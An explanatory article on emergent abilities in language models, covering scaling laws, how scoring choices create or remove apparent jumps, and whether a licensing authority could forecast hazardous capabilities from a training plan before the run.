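# Emergent abilities in AI models and whether regulators can predict dangerous capabilities before training

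## What a licensing authority would need to predict before a training run

Emergent abilities are skills that large AI models have, that smaller models of the same kind lack, and that no one would have expected from tests on the smaller models. The term came into wide use for language models in 2022, and researchers have argued since then over whether the jumps in ability are real or come from the way people score the tests. The dispute matters for regulation because some proposals would require a developer to obtain a licence before training a very large model. The licensing authority could not test a model that does not exist yet, so it would have to predict the model's abilities from the plans for the training run and from the behaviour of smaller or older models.

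A regulator deciding whether to approve a model's release can test the model, but one deciding whether to approve a training run has only the developer's plan. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types, describes approval regulation as barring a firm from marketing a product, or in some cases even developing it, until experiments on the product have satisfied a regulator that it is safe. Since there is no model to test before training, under the proposal applicants would submit "estimates of capability progression" at that stage, with a timetable and security measures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly lists "evidence of expected capabilities" among the things a developer would probably submit. The argument for requiring approval this early is that a trained model can do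 harm before its release if someone steals it or the developer uses it internally.

### Pretraining, post-training and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers feed the model huge amounts of text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and adjust the parameters to make it better at predicting the next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward it for good answers, until it follows instructions, writes working code or reasons at length before answering. During a run, they save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints,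 which they can test. An authority could not use these checkpoints to decide whether to grant a licence before training, but they would help if it kept the power to stop a run.

Developers measure progress in pretraining by the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, so a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.53 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8 per cent for the correct token, and a loss of 1.96 to about 14 per cent.

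### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Jared Kaplan and colleagues described the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020): in one version of their formula, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. The form now in most common use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models, the smallest with 70 million parameters and the largest with over 16 billion, and fitted this formula to the results:

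L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the added loss from the limited amount of training text. The values of E, A, B, a and b come from the fit. As a rule of thumb, a training run takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

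Suppose a developer has trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and wants to predict the loss of a model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times more text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. For the small model, the two penalties are each about 0.36, so the loss is 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.36, or 2.53 using unrounded values. For the large model, the penalties are about 0.07 each and the loss is 1.96. The developer can make this forecast before starting the larger run, which would use 10,000 times as much computing power.

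The same sum with the original (unrounded) constants gives the last column below.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 2.11 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 1.90 |

Both sets of constants describe the same experiments. Their predicted losses agree for the small model but differ by 0.06 for the large one, which is enough to matter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same computing budget as Gopher, an older model that had 280 billion parameters and was trained on far less text. With the refitted constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Alongside that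 0.03 difference, Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

The fits disagree because the original fitting program stopped too early and the published constants were rounded too coarsely, as Besiroglu and colleagues found using 240 data points they read off a published chart. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still prints the rounded constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that the practical advice to increase parameters and training text together still holds.

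A fit also depends on how carefully the small models were trained. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying the training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. They needed 256 to get an accurate one, and they caution that even then, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors. An authority that received a developer's curve would want to know how many combinations the developer had tried. Still, predictions of loss are remarkably good by the standards of forecasting new technology.

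### The four links

A licensing authority would need to predict harm from a training plan. This takes four steps, each building on the last: predicting the loss that the planned computing power will produce, the test scores that go with that loss, the hazardous capability that goes with those scores, and the harm that follows from the capability. A hazardous capability is a skill that could contribute to large-scale harm, for instance in cyber attacks or in making biological weapons. Scaling laws cover only the first step, from computing power to loss.

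Predicting test scores from loss is much less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved along a smooth, predictable curve as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other tasks, scores got worse as loss fell, went up and down, scattered, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. In one comparison, using a different text reversed the conclusion about which training data gave the better model. The 39 per cent figure comes from one family of experiments and may not hold elsewhere, and Lourie, Hu and Cho think better techniques may improve it.

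One reason for the trouble is that loss is an average over all tokens. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that the usual calculation weights every token equally, although some tokens matter far more than others to whether a model can do a particular task. A model could get much better at predicting the few tokens that are crucial to a chemical argument while its average loss hardly changed.

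Models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, whatever their size or design, provided that they were trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues rely on this in their work on small models. It is of limited help to a licensing authority, because a developer planning a new frontier model will usually change the data, and there is no earlier model to compare with if the new one is expected to reach a lower loss than any before it. Two models with equal loss can also share abilities that nobody predicted for either one.

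Post-training widens the gap further, since the formula describes only pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift test performance substantially without any change in pretraining compute. This matters more than it used to, because improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that nearly every major regulation of frontier AI, in force or in draft, assumed that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capability, and that such rules become less effective as that assumption weakens. A developer applying for a licence before training may not yet have chosen its post-training methods.

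There is no accepted formula for inferring hazardous capability from test scores. A model may answer examination questions about viruses correctly and still give little help to someone trying to grow one. The relevant quantity is uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the other help available to them. Measuring it requires trials with human participants. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, cites a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks. Such trials on GPT-4 came almost a year after its release. CSET doubts that anyone could easily devise a simple, continuous measure for predicting the scale at which a future model would change the result. Ordinary tests are also flawed because many are narrow and some models were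 trained on the questions.

The last step, from capability to harm, depends on much besides the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that showing a system can complete a task does little to establish when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether the conditions of its deployment allow the damage. Harm also depends on who has access, which safeguards are in place and how well the targets defend themselves. Scaling laws include none of these factors, but a regulator can partly control them through licence conditions, so this step relies less on prediction alone than the others do.

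### Two meanings of emergence

The stated worry about licensing is usually that dangerous skills might "emerge". The word has two meanings, and people slide between them.

AI research takes its meaning of "emergent" from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance. An often-cited example is three-digit addition, on which successively larger versions of GPT-3 scored 1, 8 and 80 per cent.

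The older meaning of emergence belongs to the study of complex systems and concerns how a whole relates to its parts. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces it from the philosopher G. H. Lewes in 1877 through the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different." *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses the example of a fluid. One could in principle describe a fluid by tracking every molecule, but it is far simpler to use total mass, pressure and a few laws connecting such quantities. The fluid's properties are emergent because this shorter description works, and they need not appear abruptly. For language models, Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word for cases where a network that performs a task well has also formed a new and more compact internal representation.

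The 2022 definition of emergence is the relevant one for a licensing decision, because it concerns what an observer could have predicted from smaller models. On a loose reading of the older sense, everything a language model can do is emergent, since programmers specify how it learns rather than writing its skills by hand. This includes skills that grew slowly and exactly on trend, so this reading doesn't help a licensing authority judge whether its forecast will be right.

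### Sharp, predictable, tested for

Even that definition combines different questions. The first is whether an ability rises sharply, with the score going from near zero to high over a small increase in scale. The answer may depend on what one plots. CSET notes that the formal definition does not mention suddenness, although Wei and colleagues clearly have it in mind.

A sharp rise can still be predictable. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. Conversely, some of the scores that Lourie and colleagues examined drift up and down without any jump and are still no use for extrapolation. An authority can live with a sharp rise if it knows roughly where the rise will be. It should also insist that the prediction be made in advance, because a measure discovered after the jump that makes it look smooth in hindsight would not have helped anyone deciding beforehand.

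Finally, a forecast needs a series of past measurements to extend, and for many skills no such series exists. Wei and colleagues concede that researchers probably do not know the full range of tasks that existing models can perform from a few examples. Methods of use also change after training. Asking a model to work step by step, for example, can make it much better at mathematics, so earlier tests will have understated what it could do. A failed test is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt may succeed. An ability could therefore improve gradually and predictably over several generations of models and still surprise everyone when somebody first tests for it.

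## Benchmark scores across model sizes, and the same outputs scored differently

The first evidence for emergent abilities was a side result of making models larger. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave all eight the same tests. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, includes ten arithmetic tasks with 2,000 problems each. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, and only exact answers earned credit. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and scored below 10 per cent on the other eight tasks. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 100 per cent on two-digit addition, 94 per cent on three-digit subtraction and 29 per cent on two-digit multiplication.

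Memorisation explains little of this. A search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions. The model also often failed to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculation rather than recall.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reported that, in the same family of models whose scores had jumped, the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size, both for arithmetic questions and for a simple factual question. The answers themselves changed in stages. When asked about the first and second presidents of the United States, the smallest models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger models gave most of the probability to George Washington both times, and only models larger than these got both right.

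### Jumps in the early surveys

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper from the AI developer Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued more generally that a model's overall loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not, because any single task contributes little to the average. They compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. They also warned that harmful abilities might appear at scale and be similarly hard to anticipate.

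The table lists their examples and one more from the GPT-3 paper. The score for the smaller Gopher model comes from the survey by Wei and colleagues.

| Task | Model family | Smaller model (parameters) | Larger model (parameters) | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | GPT-3 | 8% (13 billion) | 80% (175 billion) | 13 |
| Two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 | under 10% (13 billion) | 29% (175 billion) | 13 |
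| MMLU (chance is 25%) | Gopher | about 25% (7 billion) | 60% (280 billion) | 39 |
| Writing short programs | Google models | 6% (68 billion) | 13% (138 billion) | 2 |

The Gopher series had no model between 7 and 280 billion parameters, a fortyfold gap, so these data can't show whether the score jumped at some point or climbed steadily. The two programming models are close in size, but the larger one scored only 7 points higher.

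A much larger collection of examples came from BIG-bench, a set of more than 200 tasks contributed by researchers. Its organisers looked for "breakthrough" tasks, on which scores stay flat over a range of model sizes and then rise sharply. Berti and colleagues report that clear cases included spotting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and doing arithmetic with modified rules. The organisers noticed that the leaps disappeared when they gave partial credit.

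Wei and colleagues then sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by how scores changed with model size. They listed 58 as improving smoothly and 25 as first jumping with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA. Others jumped only with PaLM, a later Google model with up to 540 billion parameters, or stayed at chance for every model, and 40 fitted no category. Two of the researchers sorted the tasks by judgement, so the results are open to dispute. They classed identifying chemical elements as smooth, for example, while the BIG-bench organisers counted it as a breakthrough task.

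In this survey, the type of task did not predict whether performance would jump, which bears on licensing. Analogies, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the highest shares of jumps. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share, although they supplied the most famous examples.

The same ability appeared at different sizes in different models. On the BIG-bench arithmetic task, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA only at 68 billion. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the largest versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not. It took slightly less computing power to train than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. A licensing rule based on computing power alone would have ranked these models wrongly for those tasks.

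Experts have also misjudged what it would take to improve a score. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers thought its design or training objective might be to blame and suggested trying another kind of model. PaLM, a larger model with the same basic design, later beat chance.

### How steady gains produce a sudden rise

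Suppose a task has L steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. An all-or-nothing metric counts an attempt as correct only if every step is right, which happens with probability p^L. A continuous metric gives credit for partial progress, for example by counting the correct steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of 32 | Success on a 4-step task | Success on a 32-step task |
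|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24.0 | 32% | 0.01% |
| 80% | 25.6 | 41% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 28.8 | 66% | 3% |
| 95% | 30.4 | 81% | 19% |
| 98% | 31.4 | 92% | 52% |
| 99% | 31.7 | 96% | 72% |

When the model's chance of getting each step right rises from 0.90 to 0.98, it gets on average fewer than three more steps right out of 32, but its chance of finishing the task rises from 3 to 52 per cent. Below 0.80, the chance of finishing is so small that most tests would record zero. As a rule of thumb, a model has an even chance of finishing when its error rate per step falls to about 0.7 divided by the number of steps, which is roughly 2 per cent for 32 steps. A real cyber attack test has 32 steps.

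In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this mechanism to explain the published jumps. They start from a loss per token that falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the correct token is e^(−loss), and an answer of L tokens is right with probability e^(−L × loss). If the loss on the task falls as a power of N, the score becomes

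success = e^(−c/N^a)

where c grows in proportion to L and a measures how fast the loss falls. Making the answer longer moves the rise to larger models. The steepness of the rise, on a chart where each step along the axis multiplies the model size, depends on a. No sudden change inside the model is necessary.

The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and real tasks break both assumptions. In general, the chance of finishing is the chance of getting the first step right, times the chance of getting the second right given success on the first, and so on. The results can differ from p^L in either direction:

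- **Some tasks are easier throughout.** If a model gets 99 per cent of steps right on half of its tasks and 81 per cent on the other half, its average is 90 per cent. It finishes 36 per cent of 32-step tasks, against the 3 per cent that p^L predicts.
- **One step is much harder.** With 31 certain steps and one that succeeds a tenth of the time, the average is 97 per cent and p^L gives 40 per cent. The true figure is 10 per cent, and progress depends entirely on the hard step.
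- **The model can retry.** If it can recognise a failed step and has a fresh 90 per cent chance at a second attempt, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the whole task 72 per cent.

GPT-3 scored 80 per cent on three-digit addition, which corresponds to getting each digit of the answer right about 94 per cent of the time if errors are independent. At that rate it should have scored about 70 per cent on five-digit sums, but it scored 9 or 10 per cent, so its accuracy per digit was evidently lower on longer sums. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that their independence assumption is untrue and that the error rate is not constant, and they acknowledge using a crude approximation in their appendix. They claim only that the curves have the right general shape.

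### Scoring the same outputs again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic, on BIG-bench and on image models. For arithmetic, they used the four GPT-3 models then publicly available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When only exact answers counted as correct, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model, as earlier work had found.

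They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens you would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. On this metric, performance improved gradually with model size instead of jumping. With longer answers, accuracy fell roughly geometrically, as p^L implies, and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers, so the earlier zeros had come partly from having too few test problems.

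For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the models, so they used published results to check which scoring methods produced jumps. An automatic measure found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and a list annotated by hand by Jason Wei had them under 4. More than 92 per cent of the jumps on that list occurred under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, and none otherwise. On a question with two options, a model goes from zero to full marks when the probability it assigns to the right one rises from 49 to 51 per cent.

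They also used the Brier score to rescore LaMDA on tasks where its multiple-choice grade had jumped, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right option.

This part of the evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. Counting the metrics that show jumps ignores how many tasks use each metric. If most tasks use exact match or multiple choice, most jumps will occur there whatever their cause. Berti and colleagues also object to the automatic measure of jumps, which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst scores by a typical change between neighbouring sizes. They report that Schaeffer and colleagues counted only values above 100 as jumps. A family scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent gets only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. The LaMDA comparison covered three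 tasks, and Berti and colleagues read one of them as having shown no jump originally.

Schaeffer and colleagues also make the fair statistical objection to the surveys that a few combinations of task, metric and model family would look like jumps by chance. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 possible combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues put it at about a million).

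Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to create sudden abilities in vision models by changing the scoring. As far as they knew, nobody had reported such abilities in these models before. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the score rose sharply. They got similar jumps by requiring one kind of network to classify several handwritten characters in a row correctly, and another to do the same with handwritten digits. A harsh score can therefore produce a jump where progress is gradual, though this does not prove that every jump in language models has that cause.

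Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in their paper should be taken to mean that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. They say that some of the published ones appear to be products of the analysis and that others might be real. Schaeffer goes further in *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), where he says of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support that, because the researchers rescored existing models and did not use the smaller ones to predict a larger one.

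### When zero does not mean zero

A model can improve steadily and still score zero if the test is too small. Suppose its true success rate is 1 in 10,000, which is what p^L gives for a 32-step task when the model gets 75 per cent of steps right. The chance that n independent tries all fail is 0.9999^n, which drops to 5 per cent only at about 30,000 tries. A test with 2,000 problems would record no successes about four times out of five. Long tests are expensive, so evaluators may run only ten tries, and by the same 5 per cent threshold, ten failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 26 per cent.

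Seeing one success also takes far fewer tries than measuring the success rate. Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20 per cent either way takes roughly a hundred successes, which means about a million tries.

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured very low success rates by sampling a very large number of answers. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly until it gives a set number of correct answers, r. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r at 1 or 2 and stopped at a limit such as 100,000 attempts. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test succeeded around once in 100,000 attempts, and this rate improved steadily with model size.

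Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the formula given above, success = e^(−c/N^a), to the smaller models and used it to predict the largest one's score on a set of programming problems. The prediction was off by 0.05 per cent. Because they forecast the all-or-nothing score itself, this is better evidence of predictability than a smooth curve in another metric. But 2.4 billion parameters is tiny compared with frontier models, and the models in each series shared one design and one mixture of data.

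The same formula works surprisingly well on GPT-3's addition scores, the most famous example of an unpredictable jump. Fitted to scores of about 1 per cent at 6.7 billion parameters and 8 per cent at 13 billion, it gives 79 per cent at 175 billion, where the actual score was 80. The close match is partly luck, since the formula would give 87 per cent if the 1 per cent score were really 0.5, or 71 if it were 1.5. The calculation was also made after the fact, using a formula chosen by people who already knew how such curves turn out.

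PassUntil has limits that matter for hazardous skills. It needs a quick and reliable way to check each answer, which exists for code but not for advice on growing a virus. It also does not work where guessing often succeeds, as on multiple-choice tests, a problem that Schaeffer and others studied separately in 2024. Even on open-ended questions, a model can give the right answer by chance, so Hu and colleagues had to remove film titles such as "It" from one task.

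The estimate is also rough when r is small. For a question with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, r/K is on average about nine times the true rate if r is 1 and about twice the true rate if r is 2, because a few lucky early successes dominate the average.

On some tasks, Hu and colleagues found what they call accelerated emergence, in which success rises faster with model size than the formula predicts. A forecast from small models would then underestimate a larger model's success, which is the more dangerous error for a licensing authority.

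### Which score matters

Jason Wei's main reply to the critics, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, is that people often care most about the all-or-nothing score. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues make the same complaint about edit distance. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and an answer of 2,724 is only one edit away by their count but wrong by 7,000.

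They also point out that the results of Schaeffer and colleagues' larger arithmetic test look smooth partly because they are plotted on a logarithmic vertical axis. On the longer answers, accuracy still rises from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent at the largest model. This is true, but a steep rise can still be predictable, and a forecaster would sensibly use whatever scale makes the curve straight.

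Wei's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that at the time he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth substitute metric let people predict the score they care about, though he agrees it would be very valuable if it did. His 2022 survey had checked six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped. On all six, the loss improved while the ordinary score was still flat, but this did not help the researchers predict when the score would rise. Some jumps also appear under continuous metrics. In the survey's phonetic-alphabet transcription task, for example, the loss itself has a kink. Wei adds that developers had predicted GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of the computing power, while other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the computing power.

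Hu and colleagues' result partly meets this challenge, for small models and for tasks with a simple check. But small errors in forecasting per-step accuracy, p, become large errors in p^L, the success rate on a task of L steps. If a developer forecasts that its next model will get 95 per cent of steps right, give or take 3 points, the forecast is good by most standards, yet it implies a success rate anywhere between 7 and 52 per cent on a 32-step task. A regulator could have a smooth, well-fitted curve for per-step accuracy and still not know whether the model would usually fail at the whole task or succeed about half the time.

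Rescoring can show whether a particular published jump hid gradual improvement, as it did for exact-answer arithmetic in GPT-3. Regulators cannot use it to predict what an untrained model will do, because it requires the larger model's outputs. A forecast requires someone to specify the metric, the formula and the expected score before the larger model exists, rather than pick a continuous metric after the jump. Most of the evidence also comes from harmless tasks and models published between 2020 and 2022, so it provides little information about how regularly dangerous skills would improve with model size.

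### Harm and whole tasks

Harm often depends on the whole task succeeding. An intruder who completes 28 of the 32 steps needed to steal a company's database has not stolen it, and a biological agent that fails at the last stage of production infects nobody. Wei's argument is therefore stronger here than in arithmetic, and a regulator who saw only a smooth curve of partial credit could badly misjudge how soon the danger would arrive. Partial scores still give the better early warning, because a model that goes from 24 to 29 steps out of 32 has improved a great deal even if it has not yet completed an attack.

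Partial progress is also dangerous when people can supply what the model lacks. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes 3 per cent of 32-step attacks alone. If a skilled attacker handles 20 of the steps without error and leaves the model the other 12, the pair succeeds 28 per cent of the time. With a novice who can add nothing, the success rate stays at 3 per cent. Forecasters therefore have to specify who is using the model when they predict success on the whole task.

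Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. An attacker with a 3 per cent chance per attempt has roughly even odds of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, provided that failures use few resources and do not alert the target. Software can sometimes be attacked thousands of times with little effort, so even a success rate of 1 in 10,000, which nearly any ordinary test would record as zero, may be useful to an attacker. In laboratory work, however, each failed attempt uses up materials and weeks of time. An authority reading a developer's test results would need the score for each step and the number of attempts behind every reported zero, and it should treat a high failure rate as reassuring only where each attempt takes substantial time or resources.

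## Theory and controlled training runs on how single skills appear

Rescoring can remove a jump that the metric created, but it can't rule out that some skills appear abruptly. Researchers look for such skills by training their own models and testing them at many points during training with continuous metrics. If skills do appear abruptly, researchers also need to explain why the loss still falls smoothly.

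### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation. They suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. One might be a single fact, another the rule for continuing a numbered list. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, with nothing in between. It learns the most useful ones first, so its performance depends only on how many it has learned, n. The frequency with which text calls for a skill falls as a power of the skill's rank:

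p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

Here p_k is the share of tokens on which the k-th most used skill helps, and α sets how quickly the frequencies fall. To keep the sum simple, Michaud and colleagues assume that each token depends on at most one skill. The loss on a token is b if the model lacks the skill and a if it has it. The average loss is then a, plus (b − a) times the share of tokens whose skill is still missing. Adding up the missing frequencies gives approximately

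L = a + c/n^α

where c is a constant. This has the same form as a scaling law, with a floor and a penalty that shrinks as a power.

The table shows this for α = 1, assuming each missing skill adds 2 nats to the loss. A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms. Reducing the loss by 2 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 7.4, for example raising it from 10 to 74 per cent.

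| Skills learned | Tokens whose skill is missing | Loss above the floor (nats) | Fall in loss from the last skill learned (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0.012 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.0012 | 0.0000012 |

Each skill appears all at once, but after the first few, the steps are too small to see, so the loss curve looks smooth. Michaud and colleagues infer a much smaller α for language models, about 0.08. With a smaller α, rare skills make up more of the total and the loss falls far more slowly.

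Two further assumptions relate the penalty to the model size and amount of text in a training plan. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills grows in proportion to the model's size N, and the penalty falls as 1/N^α. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, a skill half as common needs twice as much text, so the penalty falls more slowly with the amount of text D, as 1/D^(α/(α+1)).

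Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. Each input specifies a subtask and supplies 100 random bits, and the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, different for each subtask, is odd or even. As the networks grew, their average loss fell along a smooth power law. But networks made no progress on a given subtask below a certain size and solved it above that size, with the most common subtasks roughly first. A smooth average can therefore result from hundreds of abrupt changes, at least in data built to have this structure.

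### A skill too rare to show in the loss

A skill can be too rare to find in the loss curve, before or after training. Suppose it matters for 1 token in 100,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.00002. For the model with 100 billion parameters in the scaling-law example, raising both the parameters and the training text by 0.04 per cent would lower the predicted loss by as much. The two published sets of constants for that formula give predictions for the same model that differ by 0.06, which is 3,000 times the effect of the skill.

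The change would be obvious to someone who measured the loss on only the tokens where the skill matters. A test text of 10 million tokens contains about 100 of these, and the loss on them would drop by 2 nats. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which splitting the loss by groups of examples exposed breakthroughs that the average had hidden. It also notes that a jump on a task may come from one reusable skill or from several arriving together. To pick the right tokens, a developer must have thought of the skill beforehand, which is hard for a danger that nobody has met yet.

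### Whether language is like this

The evidence from real text is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens in Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one size. More often it dropped at several sizes, which they attribute to several skills contributing to the same prediction.

That explanation makes the theory hard to test, since both a sudden drop and a gradual improvement would fit it. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They had only one run at each size, so the sudden drops could also be noise. They tried to find the skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens by which parameters affected the predictions. Group sizes fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, but the uncertainty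 was at least 0.2.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the model to cases where developers run short of new text, so model size and data together limit the number of skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with further training steps. Other models that also assume separate skills seem to predict this better. A good fit to the loss is only indirect evidence, though, because many processes can produce a power law.

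If the theory is right, performance should improve gradually on a task that needs many skills of widely differing frequency, but jump on a task where only one skill is missing. Planning a cyber attack needs many skills, so I expect mostly gradual progress unless one of them is a bottleneck. Michaud and colleagues also suggest forecasting when a skill will appear from how often it would help predict the training text. If models need about 1,000 examples to learn a skill, one that helps on a single token in a billion would appear after about a trillion tokens. But their only method for finding skills was crude, and they applied it to a model with 19 million parameters.

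### Abilities that wait for a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The main three had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. They tested checkpoints from these runs, taken about every 43 billion tokens, on 12 benchmarks.

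On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese examination called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. At equal loss, models of different sizes showed no visible difference in scores. The models from the 28 smaller runs, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, never scored clearly above guessing on these four benchmarks.

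To check whether the metric was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability that the model gave to the right option, and the threshold remained. They also used the Brier score, here the squared errors summed over all four options. It improved before the threshold, but they argue that this meant little. A model that always answers A with full confidence scores 1.5, and one that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75, which is better, although neither model's answers depend on the question. They suspect the same problem in Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA comparison, where by their reckoning only the largest model did better than a blind guess.

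This is good evidence that a continuous metric doesn't always remove a threshold, but it covers only the two multiple-choice tests. On the word problems, Du and colleagues counted only exact answers, so steady gains on each step could still explain the late rise. The curves also change slope at a loss of 2.2 rather than jumping. Someone with results from just below that loss could have extended the trend, but someone whose best model was still at 2.3 would have seen four flat curves.

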